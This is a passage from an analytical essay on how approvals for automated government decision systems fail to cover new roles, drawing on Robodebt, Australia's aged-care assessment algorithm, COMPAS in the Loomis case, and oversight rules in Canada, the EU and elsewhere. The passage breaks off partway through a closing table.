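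A computer that is authorised for use in decisions can still fail to do what the law requires. Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, jobseekers must attend appointments and look for work in return for income support. In 2022 Parliament gave decision-makers discretion over whether to cut off a payment. The "predominantly automated" system ran for more than two years without a step for exercising that discretion, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*.

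The automated system in the Targeted Compliance Framework cancelled payments without considering jobseekers' circumstances. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the cancellations were not lawful. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025) puts the number of cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024 at 964, while Information Age's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers benefits* gives a higher figure.

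Section 6A already let the secretary use a program for any decision under social security law, so the agencies had the power to automate. But the law now required someone to exercise discretion, and the program had no step for doing so. An official might well have cancelled some of the same payments, but that would not make the automatic cancellations lawful. The broad approval in section 6A helped little because nobody had to check it against the new discretion before the system continued cancelling payments.

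The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* describes a pause in decisions, a legal review and an independent review of the IT system. These steps came after people had lost their income. A check on the day the law changed could have prevented the cancellations.

The NDIS Act requires the chief executive to take reasonable steps to test automated programs, and the NDIA to tell people when a computer acted, but failing to do either does not in itself make the action invalid. The government justifies this by saying that doubt about thousands of automated decisions a day could interrupt people's support. A participant can still go to court if the program did not allow for a discretion, as happened with the jobseekers, but would not win just by proving that nobody tested the program.

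## Whether approval for one role carries over to another

A public body that has approval to use a system in one role may want to use it in another. Suppose a benefits department has used a tool for two years to choose which claims its officers check, and a director now wants the tool to refuse claims. The director argues that a second approval would only repeat the first, because the model and the data it uses are the same and its measured accuracy has not changed.

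The conclusion could be wrong even if all three statements are true, because whoever approves a tool has to judge how its mistakes would affect people, and that depends on the tool's role.

### One tool in two roles

The department receives 10,000 claims in a month. Of these, 200 are improper, meaning that it should not pay them. The tool flags 160 of the improper claims and 980 of the 9,800 proper ones.

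| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper claims | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Proper claims | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| All claims | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Only 14% of the flagged claims are improper, but that is good enough for choosing which claims to check. If officers checked 1,140 claims at random, they would find about 23 improper ones. If they check the 1,140 that the tool flags, they find 160, but 980 people with proper claims also go through a check before they get their money. If the tool refuses the flagged claims instead, those 980 people are denied a payment they are entitled to, about six of them for every improper claim stopped.

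Suppose each claim is worth £600 and each check costs £40 in staff time. Checking all 1,140 flagged claims costs £45,600 and stops £96,000 of improper payments, provided the officers decide every case correctly. Automatic refusal stops the same £96,000 without any checks, but it also withholds £588,000 from people entitled to it. The department's accounts would show refusal as the cheaper option, because the £588,000 would count as money not spent.

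The director's accuracy figure does not show this, because the tool is right about 8,980 of the 10,000 claims, or 89.8%, in either role. Paying every claim unread would be right 98% of the time, so the figure is a poor reason to approve the tool for any role. An approving official needs separate figures for the two kinds of error, and needs to know how each kind would harm the person affected in the proposed role.

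The first approval covered a tool whose flags an officer would check, so it is misleading to justify removing that check by saying that the model is the same. If the tool flagged 980 proper claims and officers wrongly refused 5% of them, 49 people would lose a payment. Without the officers, all 980 would lose one, even though the code had not changed.

A record can be accurate enough to justify investigating a case but not to decide it. For example, a claimant's address might differ between two databases because one omits flat numbers, which an officer can sort out with a phone call. Before Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials had long used mismatches between tax and benefit records to choose whom to investigate, and they often asked employers for details before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, a mismatch led to a demand for repayment unless the recipient disproved it.

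The change of role also makes the department's later data on errors less complete. While officers check flagged claims, they find out which flags were wrong. After the switch, the department learns of a mistake only when someone challenges a refusal. If 300 of the 980 people wrongly refused challenge the decision and win, the department will record 300 mistakes among 1,140 refusals and may conclude that the other 840 were correct, when only 160 were.

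Approval for a larger role doesn't necessarily cover a smaller one either. With a much higher cut-off, the tool might flag 20 improper claims and one proper one. Some departments would accept that error rate for automatic refusals with a quick appeal. The same setting would be nearly useless for choosing which claims to check, because it would miss 180 of the 200 improper ones.

The director still has a point about wasted effort. If the claims are similar, the measured error rates, security tests and data documentation all remain valid, and repeating that work would delay useful changes. Officials would need to judge again whether the errors are acceptable and repeat any test of how staff handled the output. A second approval could therefore be much shorter than the first, but it would have to address the 980 people.

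### What different rules treat as a new use

In its guide to the directive on automated decisions, the Government of Canada tells departments to treat an existing system as new if they modify its scope or functionality in a way that could affect the decision. Its unusually specific examples are upgrading what the system can analyse, applying it to different clients, and using it for a related or different service, including by giving it to another department. A system does not count as new after regular maintenance, security patches, a move to cloud hosting, or retraining that does not significantly affect the analysis.

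None of these examples describes a tool that analyses the same claims in the same way but now refuses them instead of sending them to an officer. The director should still expect this change to count, because the list is open-ended and refusing claims is hard to see as anything but new functionality that affects the decision. A director who looked only at the examples could easily conclude that the change doesn't count.

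If the change counts, the department completes a new impact assessment, which indicates whether new duties apply. However, a system can move from advising to refusing and stay at level II, as in the earlier example, and a level II system needs no specific approval to operate. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (autumn 2024) proposed that the responsible official approve the assessment, and approve it again when functionality or scope changes. It also proposed that departments document every human override and use the records to correct problems. Those records would be some of the best evidence on whether a tool is ready to work without an officer.

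Under the EU's AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. A public body must follow the instructions. A change is a "substantial modification" if it was not planned in the original assessment and either alters the intended purpose or affects compliance with the Act's requirements. A high-risk system then needs a new conformity assessment, and if a public body made the change, it takes on the provider's duties.

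Whether approval carries over depends on how the provider words the system's purpose. If the instructions describe a tool "for selecting claims for review by an officer", using it to refuse claims clearly changes the purpose. If they describe a tool "for assessing eligibility for benefits", the wording arguably covers both selecting and refusing claims, and the provider has a commercial reason to prefer this broader wording. The provider of a benefits system also normally carries out the conformity assessment itself, so even a new assessment need not involve anyone outside the provider.

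Under the Act, if a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider determined and documented at the first assessment are not substantial modifications. This makes sense for scheduled retraining within stated limits, because a full assessment every month would be burdensome. But this exemption would be a poor way to approve a move from selecting claims to refusing them. A provider could describe the second role in advance, but evidence about how officers use a tool is of little help in predicting what will happen when they are no longer involved.

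Public bodies that use high-risk systems will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, and update the assessment when it is out of date. The assessment includes the process in which the body uses the system and the arrangements for human oversight. This duty is more likely than the provider's documents to reveal a change in the system's role, but like most duties for these systems, it does not start until December 2027.

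Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, an organisation may not use personal data in a way incompatible with the purpose for which it collected the data. To judge compatibility, it considers the link between the old and new purposes, the context, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for people and the safeguards. This test is useful when a score is reused for a different purpose, as when the Dutch benefits agency passed scores from its risk model to teams doing other work. It is less useful for the director's proposal, because checking claims and refusing them both serve the purpose of paying the right people. Other GDPR rules apply more directly. Article 22 covers refusal without an officer, and the department would have to review its data protection impact assessment because the risk had changed.

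Under surveillance ordinances in Oakland and San Francisco, a city department needs the elected council's approval to acquire surveillance technology. It needs approval again to use existing technology, or the information it produces, for a purpose, in a manner or in a place that the council has not approved. Suppose a council approved number-plate cameras to alert officers to stolen cars. Using them to issue fines automatically would be a new purpose, and letting an alert trigger a stop without an officer checking it would be a new manner of use. "Manner" is the closest term to "role" in any of these rules. But the ordinances cover only surveillance, so they probably wouldn't apply to most software for deciding benefit claims.

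In 2022 the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars, proposed model rules that legislators can adopt for assessing the impact of algorithmic systems in public administration. The rules cover both systems that support officials and systems that make decisions. An authority would assess a system before using it and again after a significant change, and would involve outside experts and the public when the risk is high. Legislators who adopt the rules would do well to state that a change in a system's role is significant even if the software stays the same.

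The table shows how four of these rules would apply to three changes the benefits department might make. The last row assumes that the ordinance covered the department's tool.

| Rule | Retraining on newer claims | Using the tool for another benefit | Refusing claims instead of selecting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Counts only if it significantly affects the analysis | Counts | Probably counts, but is not among the examples |
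| EU AI Act | Counts if unplanned and it affects compliance | Counts if outside the intended purpose | Counts if outside the intended purpose |
| GDPR purpose limitation | Usually compatible | Depends on the link and the consequences | Probably the same purpose |
| City surveillance ordinance | Usually does not count | Counts as a new purpose | Counts as a new manner of use |

On the whole, these rules work better for detecting a new group of people or a new service than for detecting a new role. They also depend on somebody changing the system, but a public body can give software a larger role by changing a staff manual, as an Australian department did in 2025.

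### How Australia's aged-care assessors lost the override

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), the aged-care system described earlier whose results assessors mostly cannot change, began as a questionnaire. In February 2021, a royal commission recommended replacing two assessment programmes with a single process, and the health department developed the IAT to collect the answers. An assessor interviews an older person and records how well the person walks, washes, remembers and copes, using up to 11 established clinical tests where relevant.

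An algorithm then converts the answers into one of eight levels of funding for continuing help at home, or classifies her as ineligible. Internal documents in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) describe three layers, which cover in turn what she can do, how much help she already has with the rest, and "compounding factors" that make her case more complex than others like it. A second algorithm sets her priority in the queue.

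The department ran a three-month trial from April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments, mainly to get data for refining the classification. It then hired Taylor Fry, an analytics consultancy, to review whether the data were fit for building a classification that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly determining funding. Taylor Fry did not review the modelling. It considered it important that a person might still make the final decision, and its review did not cover whether the system would perform "sufficiently well to remove the role of a human decision-maker".

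The review also found that fewer than 3% of participants took the tests for incontinence or depression, probably because most did not meet the criteria, so each test had at most about 660 results. Hardly anyone took the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors of the tests' importance. Despite these gaps, the data were of some use for a tool that an assessor could correct. But when a person has dementia or depression, an assessor might well see something that the recorded answers miss.

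Taylor Fry understood that substantial testing would follow and that the results would inform how much of the final responsibility stayed with a person. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a Senate inquiry heard that the government decided in the lead-up to the May 2024 budget to remove the override. The decision therefore came before the tool had produced a year of results in ordinary use.

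Assessors did not see the change for some time. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* reports that official guidance in May 2025 still let them override the tool. The manual for 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act and the Support at Home programme began, barred overrides for continuing home support. Providers and assessors said they had only a few days' notice. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a fundamental betrayal of what the group had intended, according to the aged-care news site HelloCare (2026).

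Assessors could still use the override button to recommend short-term services, such as end-of-life care, or a place in a residential home. If they used it to move someone from level 3 to level 4, the software would ask for a reason, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing planned to raise such cases with assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts. An assessor's reason for departing from the algorithm had previously been information about a client's needs, but now it could also be evidence that the assessor had broken the rules.

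Staff who had to explain the change received prepared answers. One question was how the department knew the algorithm would be right once assessors lost their clinical judgement. The suggested answer was that the algorithm "is built on data from over 22,000 assessments", that assessors still exercised judgement when they filled in the form, and that the department would monitor and update the algorithm. The director in the invented department made the same argument, and it has the same flaw here. The 22,000 assessments helped to build a classification, and the consultants who reviewed them had declined to consider whether the classification could replace a person.

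### The case for consistency

The government had serious reasons for the change. Money for aged care is limited, and two assessors can assign the same person different levels. If assessors can override the result, a family that argues well may get more than one that doesn't. The department wanted people with similar needs to get the same funding. In an interview that HelloCare reported in March 2026, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, said a qualified assessor still spent many hours gathering information, and the automated step was just the "application of the Aged Care Rules", which had to apply equally to everyone. A delegate, an official with the legal power to decide, then signs off the result.

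The department's advice was also that the law did not allow a level other than the one set by the criteria in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025. If so, even a sensible override would have been unlawful. But the government had itself just written the Rules, so this legal bar resulted from the decision to remove discretion and cannot explain it.

The number of people waiting also mattered. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals. With a fixed rule, assessors don't have to argue about levels while the queue grows.

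However, the value of this consistency depends on the recorded answers. The algorithm gives the same level to two people with the same answers, even if one has a rare condition that the form has no box for. Assessors still differ in how they fill in the form, so some of the inconsistency will have moved from the result to the answers, where it is harder to see. An assessor who thinks a level is wrong may also be tempted to record a patient as slightly worse than she is. Letting assessors override the level with a written reason would at least keep the record accurate, and the department could have limited favouritism by reviewing a sample of overrides.

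Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines the tests. Errors don't always compound, since one test can make up for another's mistake. Only evidence can settle which happens here, and Open Forum adds that no studies show how well the combined assessments predict the services people go on to need. Without such a study, the government could claim that the tool was consistent but could not show that its assessments were correct.

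People who disagree with their level have 28 days to request a review. According to figures published by Aged Care Guide, reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, or 59%. That percentage excludes 215 requests that people withdrew and 102 that had no legal standing. People mostly ask for a review when they think something has gone wrong, so the error rate across all assessments is likely to be much lower. Still, 59% is high enough to suggest that losing the chance to correct a decision at the first stage could do considerable harm, particularly to people too ill to pursue a review.

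### The Ombudsman's report and the government's response

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry into automated aged care assessments in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) welcomed the inquiry and called for human oversight and accessible review. Anderson published his report on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the system's results.

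The department had cited the 22,000 trial assessments from 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the classification algorithm. In the finding most relevant to carry-over, the Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, citing The Guardian, reports that he concluded government information gave the impression that the trials and consultations concerned the current model.

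The 200,000 assessments are much better evidence than the trial because they come from ordinary work. But the department used them to change the algorithm, so they describe the version before the change. They also date from a period when guidance let assessors override the result, so they cannot show what happens when no one may override it. Aged Care Guide reports evidence to a Senate hearing that the algorithm "was never trialled before rollout". This claim by critics is compatible with the department's account if the 2023 trial tested the questions and collected data for the algorithm, as the documents suggest. Officials also acknowledged that they had not consulted anyone on the final algorithm, according to The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*.

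The Ombudsman said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. In an internal email in October 2025, an official had written that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was not a black box. The official also noted that the Rules set out the first two layers but not the regression equations in the third, which cover the compounding factors. An expert could therefore have examined the algorithm if the department had handed over the equations. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman considered it too early to tell whether outsiders could use that information to reproduce results.

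He was blunter about the law. According to Orange City Life, he said the department had failed to grasp important parts of its own legal rules and might still not understand them. This matters because the larger role did have legal authority of a kind. Parliament had passed the Act, the government had made the Rules and the budget process had settled the policy. But the approval lacked evidence gathered for the role the tool was about to take on.

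The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people got the wrong level. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) recounts one complaint in the Ombudsman's report, from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months. The case is troubling, but one complaint can't show how the priority algorithm treats most people. The algorithm may well be accurate on average, but nobody had established that before the department removed the means of correcting it.

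The main one of the Ombudsman's ten recommendations was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower procedure for escalating complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of the year.

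Escalation is better than nothing, and it gives the department a central record of cases where assessors think the tool is wrong. But it takes the decision away from the person who has just met the client, and if "exceptional" is a strict test, ordinary mistakes will not qualify. The Ombudsman doubted that the referral procedure announced in July would be enough. The department has also introduced a way to edit completed assessments. An expert quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* criticised this as inefficient and a way of avoiding deeper questions. Editing helps if an assessor ticked the wrong box, but not if the client's answers are all correct and the level is still too low.

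HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that a Senate committee recommended in its interim report that the law be changed immediately to let clinicians override both algorithms at the point of assessment.

The legal triggers described above might not have applied to the change either. Under Canada's guide, the department could have argued that it had modified only a manual, not the system. The EU AI Act would be stronger here, because it requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output, so removing that power would affect compliance. However, the Act might not cover the IAT, because the IAT runs on fixed rules.

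A better trigger would have been the removal of the override. The department could then have run the final algorithm for a few months while assessors recorded the level they would have chosen, and asked clinicians to examine the cases where the two levels differed. Taylor Fry had called it prudent to run such a system for a period without directly affecting funding. The department already had the assessors, the form and an override button with a prompt for reasons.

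### COMPAS at sentencing

An American court faced the same issue in the *Loomis* case. Developers designed the COMPAS risk score to help corrections departments decide on treatment, supervision and parole, but in Wisconsin the scores also began to appear in the reports that judges read before sentencing.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in 2013 to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, rated him as high risk, and the trial judge mentioned this when he ruled out probation. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, partly because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret and partly because a score based on groups revealed little about him as an individual.

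The Wisconsin Supreme Court limited how judges may use the score. They may consider it when deciding whether an offender could safely serve a sentence in the community, or what conditions to impose, as long as it does not determine the outcome. They may not use it to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and they must explain the other factors that support the sentence. Each report with a score must also carry written warnings, including that COMPAS was developed for decisions after sentencing and that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population.

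Unlike the Australian department, the court treated the earlier evidence as not fully covering a new role. It also allowed some uses of the score without allowing all of them. A score with doubtful support may still be useful for choosing the conditions of supervision, because a mistake there is easier to correct than a mistaken prison term.

However, the restrictions are hard to enforce. A judge who has read "high risk" cannot easily set it aside when choosing between prison and probation. That choice is also nearly the same as deciding whether a person can be supervised safely in the community, since someone the judge considers unsafe to supervise will usually go to prison. The court upheld Loomis's sentence on the basis that the judge would have imposed it without the score. The warnings call for caution but give no guidance on how much less weight the score should receive, and the court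 did not require anyone to measure whether judges who read them sentence differently.

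## Gradual expansion and the rules meant to prevent it

An automated system's influence can grow through changes so small that nobody thinks to ask whether the original approval covers them. Critics call this function creep, usually meaning that a system has expanded beyond its original purpose. By contrast, a director who wants a tool to start refusing claims knows that this is a new role and can ask whether the approval covers it.

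In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) found that hundreds of publications a year used the term "function creep" but that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Under this definition, it is not function creep when a department scores twice as many claims in the same way. The activity has to become different in kind while each step looks like more of the same. Because people who would have objected miss their chance, the change remains open to challenge afterwards.

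An openly proposed change gives them that chance. In 2021 the agency that runs Australia's disability insurance scheme proposed replacing caseworkers' evaluations with scores, which would also have been used to generate one of 400 standard funding packages for each person. According to Bednarz and Zalnieriute, critics called this "robo-planning", and by July the plan had been dropped, at least in that form. It would have greatly changed the software's role, but people could see the change in advance.

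Whether a change was made openly or crept in does not determine whether it is good or bad, and one that crept in may help claimants. Koops also points out that "function creep" is a pejorative term, which people use to argue that a series of small steps adds up to something new and to demand a debate about it. Anyone who uses the term therefore has to show what became different in kind.

An essay from the AI Now Institute criticizes definitions like this one for treating function creep as an exception with technical causes. It argues that algorithmic systems normally expand, because the ability to take on new functions is one of their core features. This claim may be too strong for a program that calculates a fee, but it is a good reason to be wary of rules that apply only when somebody reports an unusual change.

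### How influence grows in small steps

In the benefits department of the earlier examples, a model's influence could grow in at least six ways:

- A manager lowers the cut-off, so the model selects more people.
- The workload rises, so officers have less time for each case and lean more on the output.
- A team drops a check, such as phoning the claimant, because it rarely changes the result.
- A new version of the screen preselects "refuse", and an officer who wants to pay must type a reason.
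- Another office starts using the scores for its own work.
- The supplier adds AI summaries to the case software in a routine update, and officers stop opening the files.

Each change has a sensible reason and usually falls within some manager's ordinary authority. Supplier updates and reuse by another office are particularly easy to miss. An update arrives under an existing contract, so it may never trigger a check tied to new spending, like the one behind the British register. An office that reuses another office's system did not buy it, so it may not think it has a system to declare.

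Defaults and menus can also shift authority without anyone announcing it. Bednarz and Zalnieriute describe welfare software that Ontario introduced to curb supposed over-generosity. It displaced caseworkers as the authoritative decision-makers, and they devised complicated workarounds to regain some discretion. Workarounds may help individual clients, but they also make it harder for managers to see what the software is doing.

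Small steps can add up quickly. Suppose the department's model advises officers to refuse every claim above the cut-off, including some that are correct. The table shows what happens to those correct claims, using invented figures for how often officers notice that the advice is wrong.

| Situation | Correct claims with advice to refuse, per month | Officers reject the advice in | Correct claims refused |
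|---|---|---|---|
| At approval, with a cut-off of 70 | 400 | 90% | 40 |
| The cut-off falls to 60, and time per claim nearly halves | 960 | 80% | 192 |
| Officers stop phoning claimants | 960 | 60% | 384 |
| "Refuse" becomes the default | 960 | 40% | 576 |

The model is the same throughout, and officers still make every decision. The last change raises wrongful refusals by half, which a manager might accept in return for shorter queues. But wrongful refusals have risen more than fourteenfold compared with the originally approved arrangement. A review that compares each version only with the previous one will therefore understate the change, so reviews should compare each version with the one originally approved.

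### Robodebt, step by step

Robodebt grew out of the mismatch checks mentioned earlier, in which the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits, compared the income people declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. According to the overview of the Royal Commission's final report, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), officers used to investigate about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. They read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply details. In limited circumstances, and often with the person's agreement, they averaged a yearly income across fortnights.

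Averaging is risky because these benefits depend on what a person earned in each fortnight. Suppose a man earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully declaring no income. His employer reported $26,000 for the year. Averaging spreads this into $1,000 for every fortnight, so he appears to have hidden $13,000 while on benefits.

In 2013–14, DHS had mismatches for about 260,000 people and enough staff to review about 30,000. In 2014, its staff began looking for a way to use the rest. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission, reconstructs what happened from emails and private hearings. DHS proposed to calculate debts automatically from tax data without asking employers. A policy adviser at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which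 was responsible for the policy and the law, replied in November that the method "does not accord with legislation". DHS's own analysis in December found that averaging increased debts by 13%.

In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, agreed that the departments should develop the idea and work on the legal change that DSS thought the idea required. By early March the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legal change was needed and did not mention averaging. The scheme then grew in stages.

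| Date | Change | What it removed | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Tax data could establish a debt without confirmation | Officers' inquiries to employers | A Cabinet committee |
| May 2015 | DHS would average the income of anyone who did not reply | The search for other evidence before averaging | A DHS director, by email |
| December 2015 and late 2016 | The scheme took in five more tax years | The limit to the three years first approved | The government, in its mid-year budget updates |
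| Mid-2016 | The system would add a 10% penalty if someone did not go online | Contact with the person before a penalty | DHS, which said that DSS had agreed |
| September 2016 | The online system went into full operation | Most of the officers' part in the process | DHS management, while a manager who had resisted the launch was on leave |

The email of May 2015 may be the most revealing approval. In it, the director responsible for means testing supported the process as long as people had the chance to declare their income for each fortnight and "apportionment is the last resort". But under the process, DHS treated a failure to reply as proof that it had reached the last resort. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so DHS could have expected to average most people's income.

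In February 2016, DHS accurately described the new role in material prepared for the minister, by then Christian Porter, which referred to using tax data "as the primary evidence rather than just a trigger". In April he marked the accompanying brief as noted and an oral briefing by DHS as not relevant. No rule required anyone to treat the new role as a change needing approval.

After the full launch, DHS sent 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the cases its officers had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. DHS deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online, and the debt notices did not explain how the debts were calculated.

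DHS defended the scheme by insisting that its method of calculating debts was the same as before. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) better describes the scheme as using the same calculation with different information, a change that a person who looked only at the formula would have missed.

Robodebt fits Koops's definition only in part. Cabinet adopted a new measure with a budget, so the scheme did not arise purely through gradual expansion. But ministers approved what looked like a faster version of a familiar check, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission thought it likely that two DSS managers still did not know in August 2015 that the process involved averaging. The Commission also found that a DHS official had intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that a DSS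 official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people of corrupt conduct.

The scheme continued under the names Employment Income Confirmation and Check and Update Past Income. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes* dates its end to November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data alone could not prove a debt. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government reported 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 under the later versions, so about four in five came after the public outcry. The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion.

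### Keeping a record of changes

A dated register history keeps every earlier version of an entry, so readers can see when "selects claims for review" became "refuses claims". New York City's annual reports and the US federal inventories provide part of this, because readers can compare one year's description with the next. A department can avoid showing a change by using a description that fits both roles, such as "supports fraud prevention".

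A log of threshold changes is more precise. For each change, it records the old and new values, the date, the person responsible, the reason and the number of extra people affected. Canada's impact assessment gives departments credit for an audit trail that records changes to a system. From December 2027 the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, but those records need not include a manager's reasons for choosing a threshold. Requiring a log of every threshold and the reasons for it remains a proposal, close to the record-keeping that Cobbe, Lee and Singh recommend.

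Such a log would miss a ranking, which has no cut-off to edit, and a retrained model that gives everyone higher scores. It should also record how many cases the system selects and how many cases officials never open. A department worried about fraud could keep the values confidential but show them to an auditor.

### Reviews and expiry dates

Reassessment at fixed intervals does not depend on anyone noticing a change. Canada's directive already requires departments to review their impact assessments on a schedule, though it does not set one interval for all systems. Its exemption for unmodified systems from before April 2020 is unfortunate, since old systems have had the most time to acquire new uses. A team can complete a review by copying the previous answers, but asking for current figures on selections, overrides and time per case would make that harder.

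When an approval expires, the department has to stop using the system or obtain a new approval, whereas the system usually keeps running if the department skips a scheduled review. Few such time limits apply to software for administrative decisions. Under the AI Act, an outside certificate for a system on the high-risk list will last at most four years, but providers of benefits systems normally assess their own products and need no certificate. Australian legislative instruments generally lapse after ten years unless the government remakes them, but a limit of that length would not have stopped Robodebt, which lasted little more than four years.

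Australia's tool for classifying jobseekers shows why an expiry date might help. Bednarz and Zalnieriute note that the tool survived with little refinement for nearly two decades after critics first raised its risks, and cite an argument that the main reasons were path dependence and low cost. The same factors would favour automatic renewal, because an official who refuses to renew may immediately have thousands of claims to process by hand. A lapsed approval could instead return the system to its previous role, so that the department's model, for example, would go back to selecting claims and stop advising refusal.

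### Limits on reliance and blind samples

A measured limit on reliance would set in advance how much a system may influence decisions. The department might commit to seeking new approval if its model changed more than 100 of every 1,000 decisions, measured by one of the comparisons described earlier. None of the main regimes sets such a limit, though the European and British guidance on agreement rates comes close.

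A limit on reliance should lead to a review rather than an automatic stop. Staff may follow a system more often because it has improved, and the Colorado social workers helped children by using a score well. Someone outside the department should choose how to measure reliance, because the department could define it so narrowly that its figure never reaches the limit.

The department could get the figures by repeating a blind comparison every month on a random set of cases. No general rule requires this, although the control cases for the Advances Model serve a similar purpose. A sample of 100 files can show only large changes. If officers agree with the system in 70% of them, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, and pooling four months of samples halves it.

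Officers may take more care with files they know are in the sample, and tired managers may let the sample shrink. The sample also has to include cases that the system would not have sent to an officer. Otherwise, it can't be used to check how the system selects cases for officers.

### Audits and bans

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions, covering technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use. It also said agencies should make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The government accepted its recommendations in full or in principle in November 2023. But according to IDM's report on the information commissioner's later review of 23 agencies, the whole-of-government framework is still under development. Ombudsmen and audit offices already have general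 powers to investigate.

An audit depends on the evidence it receives. When the Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in early 2017, DSS supplied a new in-house opinion supporting averaging as a last resort. It withheld the contrary advice from 2014 until the Ombudsman pressed for it, then dismissed that advice by claiming that DHS had since changed the process. The Royal Commission found this claim untrue.

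In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, criticised many technical faults but was satisfied that the system raised accurate debts on the available information. Ministers then used his report as proof that the scheme was lawful, which shows how a weak audit can do more harm than no audit. They used it even against a Senate committee that had called, in Parliament of Australia's *Conclusions and recommendations*, for a pause until the government fixed the unfairness and for a reassessment of every averaged debt.

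Australia has since acted on the Royal Commission's recommendations about how agencies respond to the Ombudsman, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The recommendations included a legal duty on departments to help with investigations and a stronger power to demand information.

Bans are the rules most clearly in force. German, Italian and French law prevents automated systems from determining certain decisions, and the EU has banned some uses of AI altogether since February 2025, including social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment. A ban needs no measurement or renewal, and a minister cannot waive it when workloads are high. But an official's token signature is enough to get round a ban on automatic refusal, and a ban on AI would not have covered Robodebt, which used arithmetic.

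### The case against more rules

Checking 100 blind files a month would cost £4,000, at the £40 of staff time per file used in the earlier example. Preventing seven wrongful refusals of £600 would outweigh that, and the department in the table above was making 576 wrongful refusals a month. However, few managers would volunteer to run the checks, because the benefit would go to claimants while the cost came out of the department's budget. The same sample would probably be a waste for a tool that sorts incoming post.

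Approval rules can also delay improvements. If a board must approve every change to a cut-off, a department that discovers it is refusing the wrong people may have to keep doing so until the board meets. Canada avoids some of this delay by exempting maintenance and security patches. Rules could also let departments make urgent corrections at once, as long as they log them and justify them within a few weeks. That exception needs a narrow definition, because a supplier could describe almost any new feature as a correction.

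The objection about box-ticking is harder to answer, and Robodebt supports it. The draft proposal of December 2014 came with a checklist on which someone had answered "yes" to whether legal risk had been assessed and "no" to whether legislation was required. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted a departmental lawyer about the draft or the checklist. Another form would have been just as easy to complete. Rules that produce a result an outsider can check, such as a blind comparison, are less vulnerable to box-ticking than rules that rely on a department's description of itself.

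### Which rule would have caught which step

The table matches each stage of Robodebt with the rule most likely to have exposed it. The status column describes the position now, not in 2015.

| Step | Rule most likely to catch it | Status | How DHS could have avoided it |
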